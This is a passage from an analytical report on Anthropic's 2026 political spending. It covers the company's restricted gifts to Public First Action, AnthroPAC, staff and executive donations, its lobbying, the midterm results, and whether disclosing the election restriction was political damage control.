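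The network's ten wins in its first eleven races look better, but Leading the Future had a similar record with the opposite policy. Win rates are weak evidence of a group's influence when it can choose candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) illustrates this with Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. By White's count, neither AI network backed an underdog.

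In November the party of the candidates mattered more than their position on AI. Democrats won control of Congress, as Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported, and most Republicans whom either network supported lost their competitive races. Public First's results follow the same pattern with one exception, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*:

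- In Colorado's 8th district, the network spent $600,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans, who lost to Manny Rutinel.
- In Alabama's 2nd district, it had spent $960,000 to help the Republican Rhett Marques win his primary. He lost in November, although the state had redrawn the district to favour his party.
- In Nebraska, it had spent about $263,000 on Senator Pete Ricketts in his primary. He kept his seat, with $13.5 million of help from the crypto industry.

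Results for much larger super PACs also split along party lines. WinSenate, which supports Democrats, had all of its $281.5 million on the winning side in the general election, while the Republican SLF PAC had 3% of its $345.1 million on the winning side, according to PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026). Across all groups, 44% of the money was on the winning side.

Carson's premise about public opinion was still sound. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a September CNN poll in which more than 75% of Americans had fears or concerns about the growth of AI. Public concern about AI most clearly affected his opponents. By 26 October Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election while holding $34 million in cash, and it put most of its money into safe seats. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the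 super PACs had realised how unpopular AI had become. In South Carolina, American Mission and a super PAC that promotes data centres spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

Leading the Future's financial advantage helped it less than Transformer had expected, because the group did not find a good way to use the money. It finished the cycle with just over $20 million unspent. Anthropic's restriction was therefore less of a handicap for the Public First network, which did not have to match a rival spending everything it had.

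Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. That fairly describes Graham's defeat, but the losses of Bores, Singer and Marques were defeats for Public First.

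## How did Anthropic and its staff use political money afterwards?

Anthropic says it kept company money out of elections after April, but its founders and employees contributed several million dollars of their own. The company also gave Public First Action a second $20 million and spent more on lobbying in six months than in all of 2025. These sums came from different people, and different rules governed their use.

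### AnthroPAC

Anthropic registered a political action committee, AnthroPAC, on 3 April, less than two weeks before Transformer reported the restriction. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026), employees may each choose to give it up to $5,000 a year, and it donates to candidates of both parties. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties*, a bipartisan board oversees it, and Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have similar committees. The contractor ban permits such committees.

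AnthroPAC had raised $403,937 and spent $321,669 by 14 October, according to Transformer's *AnthroPAC* (2026), which tracks the committee's filings. It split its money almost evenly between the parties, giving $104,000 to 43 Republican candidates, $94,250 to 38 Democratic candidates, and $15,000 to each of the four party committees that run House and Senate campaigns. On 1 December the tracker still showed no totals later than mid-October, so it probably omits gifts from the last three weeks before the election.

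Most of the recipients were sitting members of Congress, including Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, and Tom Emmer, one of the Republican leaders in the House. Four of the Republican recipients, Tom Cotton, Ashley Moody, Pete Ricketts and Kevin Hern, had also received advertising support from the Public First network. AnthroPAC gave nothing to Manny Rutinel, the Democrat who won in Colorado, or to Scott Wiener, a California state legislator running for Congress, although Anthropic employees had personally given each of them about $200,000. No candidate received more than $7,500 from AnthroPAC, which is too little to affect a race. The company seems to have given so that whoever holds office will listen to it.

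### The second $20 million

Anthropic announced its second gift to Public First Action on 21 July, arguing that the case for regulation had grown stronger since February. Its main example was Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing. The model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic warned that such a model could threaten hospitals or the energy grid in the wrong hands, and that governments needed time to prepare.

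Anthropic also asked for stricter rules than it had in February, when it listed transparency first. It now called transparency alone "insufficient". It wanted governments to be able to fine companies, verify their safety claims, and slow or block the release of models that could cause a catastrophe. Developers of such models would have to test them, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation.

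This gift carried the same restriction. Anthropic said it wanted to "raise the salience" of the policy debate. Advertisements about dangerous AI can do that, but three months before an election they may also help candidates who promise to control AI, even if the advertisements don't name anyone.

Reuters described the gift as the AI industry's latest attempt to increase its influence over policy. It reported the restriction and listed candidates the allied committees had supported, including Ricketts, Hern and the Ohio Democrat Brian Poindexter.

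The New York Post's coverage was more hostile. In *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, Earle (2026) called Public First Action a super PAC and described its support for Alex Bores as part of a $10 million effort by "Anthropic-affiliated groups". Earle also reported that some lawmakers suspected Anthropic of using safety to shut out competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat at the Center for European Policy Analysis, told the Post that regulation benefits a company when it "hinders your competitors".

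The July proposals give more grounds for this suspicion, because a newcomer would find mandatory testing and outside evaluation harder to afford than publishing a safety plan. But they would also burden Anthropic more, since a government with the power to block dangerous models could block Anthropic's, and Mythos Preview is the kind of model it would examine first.

### What the filings show about staff

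Dario Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, which may spend it for or against candidates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Public First's second-quarter FEC filing, *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), shows that five other Anthropic employees gave to the same committee in June.

| Donor | Date | Amount |
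|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | 4 May | $1,000,000 |
| Peter Lofgren | 8 June | $999,900 |
| Jan Leike | 8 June | $400,000 |
| Nicholas Joseph | 10 June | $250,000 |
| Shauna Kravec | 11 June | $500,000 |
| Adam Jermyn | 22 June | $5,000 |
| **Total** | | **$3,154,900** |

News outlets' totals for staff other than Amodei ranged from $1.26 million to $2.2 million, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic staff gave a super PAC millions* (2026), an automated comparison of the coverage. Its own figure, $2,149,900, omits Jermyn. The filing gives $2,154,900, so $2.2 million is correct after rounding and $1.26 million is much too low. Some of the confusion may come from two other donors, a Google DeepMind employee who gave $250,000 and an OpenAI employee who gave $5,000. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) gave one figure, "more than $2 million",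 for employees of all three companies.

The super PAC kept little of this money. Between 22 May and 12 June it sent $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy, the network's Democratic committee, which was supporting Bores. The super PAC had begun the quarter with about $446,000 and received roughly $255,000 from people outside Anthropic. Even if it passed on all of that money, about $2.6 million of the $3.3 million must have come from Amodei and his colleagues. The last transfer, of $2 million, came a day after Kravec's gift and 11 days before the New York primary.

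According to Citation Needed's count, most of Jobs and Democracy's spending supported Bores. Personal money from Anthropic's chief executive and staff therefore very probably helped pay for the network's most important race, on which the company's own money could not be spent. These personal donations were a minority of Jobs and Democracy's funding, which included nearly $10 million from Public First Action in the same quarter.

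Transformer's *Anthropic*, a page that separates the company's gifts from its employees', gives a wider total. By mid-October, employees had given $5.29 million to candidates and committees that Transformer connects with AI policy. This includes $790,000 that one researcher, Daniel Ziegler, gave to a committee called Dream NYC, and about $360,000 that employees gave to AnthroPAC. Six people gave about $4.1 million of the total to super PACs and Dream NYC.

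Many more employees gave directly to candidates, usually in amounts of up to $7,000. Transformer lists about $780,000 in such gifts, with the most going to Bores, Wiener and Rutinel. All seven candidates on the list are Democrats. The list may exaggerate the staff's preference for Democrats because it leaves out politicians whom Transformer does not connect with AI. Even so, employees' own gifts clearly differed from AnthroPAC's. Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, is a partial exception, having given $100,000 each to the network's Democratic and Republican super PACs in addition to the $400,000.

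Federal records do not cover donations to state campaigns. *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026) describes one group of these donations, made while the state's lawmakers were considering new AI safety rules.

### Tom Brown's gifts to Republicans

Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, gave $250,000 in 2026 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC that supports Republican Senate candidates. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, found only three earlier federal donations from Brown, totaling $3,185, none to a Republican. The first was $35 for Bernie Sanders in 2016. Brown's wife, the investor Michelle Valentine, began giving to Republicans in April 2026, while Anthropic was in court with the administration.

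*Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026) reports further donations found in state records. Brown also gave $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. A Thomas B. Brown who works at Anthropic and lives in San Francisco gave $25,000 to Project Red TX, which recruits Republicans for local office in Texas. Shultz thinks this is the same person, although the form lists the donor's occupation as "engineer".

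Brown had by then become Anthropic's main go-between with the White House. Shultz, who is openly critical of the company's leaders, calls the donations part of a "conveniently timed rebrand". The dates support that interpretation. Blackburn received Brown's gift on 7 September, a month after winning her primary, when she was almost certain to become governor. A donor who mainly wanted to affect the result would have given earlier, so Brown more likely wanted to build a relationship or show support. Brown's explanation is not public, and people sometimes change parties for reasons unconnected with their employer.

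Shultz also found that other Anthropic executives and employees donated to Blackburn within one week in late June. He suspects a fundraiser or a coordinated effort. Either would be legal, since colleagues are allowed to decide together to support a candidate.

### Lobbying and the warning to investors

Anthropic can lobby with its own money, and it spent $1,560,000 on federal lobbying in the first quarter, according to the report it filed on 20 April (Anthropic, 2026). The subjects included export controls, children's online safety, and "Supply Chain Risk and Acceptable Use Policy", the two matters at the centre of the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic was therefore lobbying Congress and the White House about the dispute while suing the government over it. The company also listed three new lobbyists, one of whom had worked at the Defense Department until January 2025.

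Anthropic spent $1,970,000 on lobbying in the second quarter, according to The Stochastic Parrot's reading of the filing. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) puts the total for the first half of 2026 at more than $3.5 million, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025. The company had an urgent reason to lobby in June, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on it and its models went offline during the negotiations that followed.

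OpenAI spent $1.2 million on lobbying in the second quarter, Microsoft $2.69 million, Google $3.57 million and Meta $5.99 million. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that Anthropic alone was now spending more than Nvidia. Anthropic's lobbying budget was large for an AI developer but well below those of the biggest technology companies.

Spending across the industry rose again in the third quarter, as AI companies faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta remained the largest spender among the big technology companies, at $5.9 million. Companies do not have to report their fourth-quarter spending until January 2027.

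Anthropic has also begun preparing for the 2028 presidential election. *Anthropic launching 'presidential engagement' effort ahead of 2028 election* (Forlini, 2026) describes a plan to advise candidates of both parties on AI policy. This gives the company a way to reach candidates without donating to them.

In October, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that its political positions could hurt the business. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the prospectus on "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026), which cites Axios, reports that the company did not name the president and said it had no plans to change its behaviour. The reported warning concerns Anthropic's views on AI safety, not its donations,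 although a hostile official could easily object to both.

### How separate are the company and its people?

| Channel | Whose money | Amount in 2026 | May it support federal candidates? | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts to Public First Action | The company's | $40 million | No, under the restriction | Anthropic's announcements |
| AnthroPAC | Employees' | $403,937 raised by 14 October | Yes, in limited amounts | FEC reports |
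| Gifts to the Public First network's super PACs | Employees' and executives' | About $3.36 million by mid-October | Yes, without limit | FEC reports, with names |
| Lobbying | The company's | Over $3.5 million in the first half | No | Quarterly lobbying reports |

A critic can call this separation a formality. The company paid for the network's public education, its chief executive paid for the network's campaigns, and both payments served the policies that Anthropic wants. Presumably, the executives can afford seven-figure cheques because of their stakes in the company. Amodei and Brown also have a great deal of control over it. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the general voting power after the share sale. A politician whom the network supports or opposes may not care much whether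 the money came from Anthropic or from the person who runs it.

Employees of a government contractor can legally make political donations with their own money, provided the company does not repay them, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic repaid anyone. Transformer notes on its list that employees' donations may not reflect the company's views. The donations support that caution. Brown gave $250,000 to elect Republican senators, while dozens of colleagues gave to Democrats and AnthroPAC gave to both parties. If the company had directed all this money, it would have been funding candidates from opposing parties.

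The reply is convincing for Lofgren, Kravec and the many researchers who gave a few thousand dollars each. It is less convincing for Amodei, who gave to the super PAC of the network the company was funding, three months after the company's first gift and in support of the same cause. Outsiders could see the two gifts as one policy even if nobody coordinated them.

The restriction still made a practical difference. Through mid-October, Anthropic's staff gave the network's super PACs about one twelfth of what the company gave the nonprofit. Personal gifts let executives take part in elections where the company's money could not be spent, but they replaced only a small part of what Anthropic could have spent there without the restriction.

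## Was the disclosure an attempt to contain political damage?

Anthropic barred Public First Action from using the February gift for elections, and about two months later it told a reporter about the restriction. The two decisions may have had different motives. The company has said what the money was for, but not why it attached the condition or why it took so long to mention it.

### Four explanations

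The political explanation is that Anthropic wanted to limit the damage from its conflict with the government. It had good reason to by April 2026, when an appeals court had just refused to suspend one of the Pentagon's designations and Anthropic had told another court that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue. Its investors were worried too. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, drawing on Reuters, reports that in early March some of them were looking for solutions through contacts in the administration. One person briefed on the talks complained of "an ego and diplomacy problem".

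Anthropic was also spending heavily to improve its position in Washington. Its first-quarter lobbying costs were more than four times those of a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune's *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* that after the contract dispute the company hired Ballard Partners, a firm known for helping clients deal with Trump's circle. Readers of the February headlines believed that Anthropic was paying to elect candidates. It would have helped the company if Republicans learned that none of the $20 million could go to their opponents.

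The timing is also suggestive, because the disclosure came in the middle of a reconciliation between Anthropic and the administration. Anthropic had launched AnthroPAC and Project Glasswing in the two weeks before Transformer's story. On 17 April, days after the story, Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, to discuss how federal agencies could use Mythos. Tech Brew's *Washington just can't quit Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the reporting on that meeting, quotes a US official as saying that "every agency" except the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's models.

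The legal explanation is simpler. Transformer asked whether the gift broke the ban on political contributions by federal contractors, and Anthropic answered with the most relevant fact under that law. Any contractor would have done the same, even if the president had not attacked it.

A less flattering possibility is that Anthropic knew people thought it was paying for campaigns and let them go on thinking so. One email to Bloomberg or Reuters might have corrected the misunderstanding. Transformer argued that the belief probably helped the Public First network, partly because Anthropic's rapid growth led people to expect many more millions. Anthropic stood to gain too, because it was funding the group to promote policies that Anthropic wanted.

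Anthropic says the money was always for public education and policy work. If so, the company had no change of plan to reveal in April. The February post is compatible with that account.

These explanations are compatible. A company could give money for education, restrict it because of the law, and still welcome being mistaken for a campaign donor.

### Hostility before the gift

The political explanation works only if the gift had damaged Anthropic's relations with the administration, or the company feared it would. Relations were poor long before February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* reports that administration staffers were annoyed in spring 2025 by, among other things, Amodei's prediction that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Most technology executives were trying to win the new administration's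 favour at the time.

The best-known attack came on 14 October 2025 from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He was replying to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that Sacks accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning that it was bending its industry's rules to its own advantage. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) described his post as the latest expression of a frustration that had been building for months.

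Amodei answered a week later with a long public statement. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) lists his main points: Anthropic had federal contracts, supported Trump's AI action plan, had hired senior former Trump officials, and shared the administration's preference for a national AI standard. Amodei also gave a fair answer to the charge about start-ups. According to 404 Media, he wrote that Anthropic had backed SB 53, a California AI safety law, only after legislators exempted all but the largest developers.

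Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic, saying "nothing could be further from the truth" (Fortune, 2025). He pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use. In his view, Anthropic had chosen to present itself as the administration's enemy.

By then, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* had already covered donations by the company's investors and directors, including more than $20 million from Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and $38 million from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Conservative critics therefore saw Anthropic as backed by Democratic donors before the company itself had given anything to Public First Action.

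### Did the gift make things worse?

The donation could easily have caused political damage. Sacks blamed Anthropic for the spread of state AI laws, and four months later the company gave $20 million to a group that was defending those laws against preemption. Someone who already believed Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture would have seen the gift as the next step in that strategy.

The White House had also shown that it could resent political spending on AI even by people it liked. Like the administration, Leading the Future wanted a national framework, and its donors included the firm of Marc Andreessen, a close Trump adviser. Yet NBC News' *'Slap in the face'* reports that the White House threatened the group's backers, who had started the super PAC without consulting it and planned to support candidates of both parties. Anthropic had funded a network that also supported both parties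 and that disagreed with the administration about state laws, so officials would probably mind its donation at least as much.

Even so, no official is publicly known to have cited the Public First Action gift against the company. Their recorded complaints are about other things:

- Trump wrote that "leftwing nut jobs" were trying to "strong-arm" the Pentagon.
- Hegseth, in a statement quoted by Fox News, said that the terms of Anthropic's "defective altruism" would never outweigh soldiers' lives. The phrase plays on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that takes the dangers of AI seriously. At a congressional hearing in April he called Amodei "an ideological lunatic".
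- Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, called Amodei a liar with a "God-complex".

An official may have complained about the donation in private or in the litigation record. But these men criticized Anthropic freely, and a large payment to a political group would have been an obvious thing to criticize if it had been on their minds.

Journalists looking for political grievances did not mention the gift either. The Fox News article on Anthropic's "political footprint" appeared in March, about a month after the gift. It covered the earlier careers of the company's policy staff, an old social media post by its new head of public policy, and the donations of Hastings and Moskovitz, but not the $20 million. Kahn's longer list in June of the ways Anthropic had antagonised Trump's circle also omitted the gift. That list included the company's hiring of several officials from the Biden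 administration, its withdrawal of legal work from two firms that settled with Trump, and Amodei's description of Trump on Facebook as "a feudal warlord". Both writers were collecting exactly this kind of material, so the two omissions are better evidence than a single one, which would mean little.

Hegseth's behaviour suggests that the gift was unconnected to Trump's order that agencies stop using Claude, which came fifteen days later. Twelve days after the gift was announced, Hegseth was still willing to keep Anthropic as a supplier on his terms, and Michael went on negotiating into March. If the gift had been the real grievance, a change in the contract would not have resolved it. Of the two courts that examined the government's motives, one attributed them to Anthropic's public criticism and the other to the contract terms.

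Donations do not seem to have driven the next clash either. In June, when export controls forced Anthropic to take its most powerful models offline, administration officials told reporters that the company had failed to "honor" an executive order on cybersecurity. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributes the episode largely to bad communication and personality clashes. The restriction had been public for two months by then and had not visibly protected Anthropic.

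### Amodei's memo

The best evidence that someone thought political money mattered to the dispute comes from Amodei. On 27 February, within hours of the announcements by Trump and Hegseth, he wrote a message of about 1,600 words to Anthropic's staff. The Information, a technology news outlet, published it on 4 March. *Anthropic's Poorly Timed Truth-Telling* (Newcomer, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the longest passage in circulation, and Kahn quotes the same words.

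In it, Amodei listed what he called "the real reasons" why the Pentagon and the administration disliked Anthropic. The first was that "we haven't donated to Trump", while OpenAI and its president, Greg Brockman, had "donated a lot". The second was that the company had not offered "dictator-style praise". He added that Anthropic had supported regulation, told the truth about matters such as job losses, and kept to its limits on military use.

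The comparison with Brockman was accurate. According to The Decoder, Brockman and his wife reportedly gave $25 million to a super PAC supporting Trump. Kahn identifies the committee as MAGA Inc. and Brockman as its largest donor. Futurism reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. The Brockmans' donation was not much larger than Anthropic's $20 million, but it went to support the president.

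Several commentators thought Amodei was right. Newcomer and colleagues called his explanation "obviously true", and Kahn called it "likely correct". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a right-leaning lobbying group that supports AI regulation, told Kahn that Anthropic had probably underestimated the influence of money in Washington.

The contrast with OpenAI is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the two companies differed in more than their donations. OpenAI had also accepted the clause on lawful uses that Anthropic refused, and it announced its deal the same day the government broke with Anthropic. Comparing the two companies therefore can't show how much the donations mattered and how much the contract did. Amodei's own memo supports the contract explanation. He wrote that near the end of the talks the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase,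 about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". Officials who mainly wanted a donation would have had little reason to bargain over a phrase about surveillance.

Amodei was complaining about money Anthropic had not given, which matters more to the question about the disclosure. He wrote fifteen days after the company announced its gift to Public First Action, but he did not name that gift among the causes of the trouble. The closest he came was the general remark about supporting regulation. If he believed what he wrote, he had little reason to expect a statement about election restrictions to help. The remedy would be to donate to Trump, or at least to Republicans. Tom Brown's later donations to a Republican super PAC and to Marsha Blackburn fit that belief much better than the April disclosure does.

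In a statement on 5 March, *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the memo's tone. He said that the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views" and was already out of date. He did not say which of its claims he now thought wrong, so he neither confirmed nor withdrew the one about donations. He also wrote that Anthropic had not leaked the memo and that "it is not in our interest to escalate this situation".

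The leak did visible harm. Semafor reported that the White House had been working on a way to calm the dispute until the memo appeared, and The Information wrote that Amodei's best hope might now be a full apology. Newcomer and colleagues concluded that the memo's publication had apparently derailed the negotiations. Hegseth had signed the designation the day before, so the leak did not cause it, but the leak may have ended a chance to reverse it. No comparable harm followed the announcement of the gift.

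### The doubts about AnthroPAC

Some of Trump's allies reacted to Anthropic's political money about ten days before Transformer's story, but that money was AnthroPAC's. The Hill's *Anthropic launches new corporate PAC to ramp up election spending* (2026) reports that "a handful of Trump-aligned figures" doubted that the committee would give to both parties, and cites the company's poor relations with the administration and its past donations to Democrats as reasons for the doubt. The article also mentions the $20 million that Anthropic had already put into the election cycle.

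This is the best evidence for the political explanation. People close to the president assumed that Anthropic's money would favour Democrats, and The Hill reported that the company had given a further $20 million to Public First Action. A public relations officer who saw that article on 3 April would have had reason to welcome a question about the gift the following week. But the sceptics were talking about the new committee, AnthroPAC. Its donations, which turned out to be split almost evenly between the parties, were a better answer to them than anything Anthropic could say about Public First Action.

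### Testing the explanations

Each explanation predicts something different about how the restriction became public, when Anthropic imposed it, how the company described it, and whether more money followed.

| If the main motive was... | Who would bring it up | When Anthropic would set the condition | How it would describe the condition | Later gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containing political damage | Anthropic, prominently | After the conflict worsened, or earlier as a precaution | Broadly, stressing support for both parties | None, or smaller ones |
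| Complying with contractor law | Anyone who asked about the law | Before paying | In terms close to the law | Any size, restricted while it had or wanted contracts |
| Profiting from ambiguity | An outsider, after a delay | At any time | As briefly as the question allowed | Fewer, once the belief had gone |
| Funding education, as Anthropic says | Anthropic, at the start | Before paying | In terms of education | More, on the same terms |

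An outsider brought up the restriction, which counts against the political explanation. In Anthropic's two earlier attempts to calm the administration, in October 2025 and March 2026, Amodei made a public statement, listed what the company and the government had in common, and made sure that officials would see it. The April disclosure would have been an odd way to reach the White House, because an unnamed spokesperson made it in answer to a question from a specialist newsletter, and Anthropic published nothing of its own about the restriction until July.

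Anthropic could conceivably have encouraged the question, but there is no evidence that it did. An article that made the network look weak would also have been of little benefit to Anthropic.

Anthropic's public silence in the six weeks before the story is even harder to reconcile with damage control. A short correction of the February coverage would have had almost no downside, but Anthropic let the reports stand even while the president was attacking it. Perhaps it told officials privately, or judged that the gift was too minor a grievance to be worth raising. The second possibility seems quite likely, but it means Anthropic did not feel it had to contain political damage from the gift.

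The timing has a more ordinary explanation. Transformer was already working on the story the week before it appeared, and the approaching campaign filings made it a natural time to ask who was paying for the network. The government's interest in Mythos separately led to the White House meeting on 17 April. The story and the meeting fell in the same week of a busy month and need not have had much to do with each other.

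Knowing when Anthropic set the condition would not settle why it did so. If Anthropic set it in February, as the company implies, it cannot have been a response to the designation, which came later. It could still have been a precaution, since Sacks had attacked the company in October. But the condition could not reassure anyone who didn't know about it, so it would have been useful only if Anthropic disclosed it later, in response to a critic who accused the company of funding campaigns.

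If Anthropic added the condition in March or April, the timing would fit the political explanation, because the company would have changed the terms while under pressure. It would fit the legal explanation about as well, since lawyers reviewing the company's dealings with the government might have noticed the contractor problem late. It would most weaken Anthropic's own explanation, that it made the gift exclusively for education.

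The April wording also favours a legal explanation over a political one, because it matches the contractor ban and does nothing to reassure a Republican governor or state legislator. A company that wanted to win over Republicans would have repeated Anthropic's February description of the group as bipartisan or pointed to the group's advertising for Republican senators, but the spokesperson's published reply did neither.

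Political caution may have shaped Anthropic's July announcement more than it shaped the April reply. In July, Anthropic said that Public First Action works with "Republicans, Democrats, and Independents", and it described the restriction in its broader form. It published the announcement three weeks after the government had lifted the last of the June export controls and less than four months before the midterms.

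The July gift is the strongest evidence against the view that Anthropic regretted its first donation. The company gave the same amount again shortly after a second serious clash with the administration, which a company trying to put a damaging donation behind it would be very unlikely to do.

A defender of the political explanation could reply that the disclosure made the second gift possible. Once people knew that the money could not go to campaigns, Anthropic could give more without seeming to take part in the election. This has some merit, but it would mean that the company saw danger only in funding elections and not in funding AI policy, although Sacks's complaint had been about policy from the start.

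The second gift also weakens the view that Anthropic wanted people to mistake its donations for campaign money. Anthropic stated the restriction in its own July announcement, so few careful readers could have made that mistake about the new $20 million. A company that mainly wanted the confusion would have had little reason to give again on those terms. Anthropic seems to have thought the education was worth funding in itself, and on this point its own account fits the facts best.

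### Why restrict the money, and why reveal it?

The motive for the restriction was probably legal, at least in part. A lawyer would have recommended the condition even if Anthropic and the president had been on good terms. Anthropic may also have wanted to fund only education, which would fit the broader terms of July. Political caution is also possible, but the condition is weak evidence for it because the company did not announce it.

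Anthropic made the disclosure because Transformer asked, and its conflict with the administration apparently did not affect that decision. If the administration had been friendly, Anthropic would almost certainly have given the same answer, because otherwise it would have left open whether it had broken the law. If Transformer had not asked, the previous two months suggest that Anthropic would have said nothing, at least for a while, even with the administration just as hostile.

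The filings due that week gave the company another reason to answer, because they would show that Public First Action had passed millions of dollars to its super PACs within two weeks of the gift. If the restriction had not been public, readers of the filings could have concluded that a defence contractor's money had gone into a congressional campaign. Public First Action had seen these figures, but it is not known whether Anthropic had.

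The legal and political motives partly overlap, because a suspected violation would have given a hostile official a reason to investigate. Someone at the company may well have thought of this when approving the reply. If "containing political damage" means only denying a hostile government grounds for an accusation, the disclosure probably did that. But almost any truthful answer that clears a company of wrongdoing would do the same, so this does not support the stronger claim that Anthropic disclosed the restriction to retreat from politics or make peace with Trump.

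Contractor law does not explain Anthropic's long silence. Neither does the company's account of its purpose, since a company that had paid only for education would normally want people to know that. The silence may have an innocent explanation. The fight with the Pentagon became a crisis within two weeks of the announcement, and correcting campaign coverage may have seemed unimportant. Lawyers may have advised the company to say as little as possible about a politically sensitive payment. A correction would also have embarrassed Public First Action just as it was trying to look like a match for Leading the Future.

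The last of these is not entirely innocent, because it means leaving a false impression in place to help an ally. No document or witness shows that anyone at Anthropic reasoned this way. But the company's press office can hardly have missed the headline on Birnbaum's article or the Bloomberg Law report a week later. It very probably knew that the coverage was wrong and chose not to correct it. Its silence had the same effect on Leading the Future and on nervous politicians whether it wanted to help the network or had larger problems to deal with.
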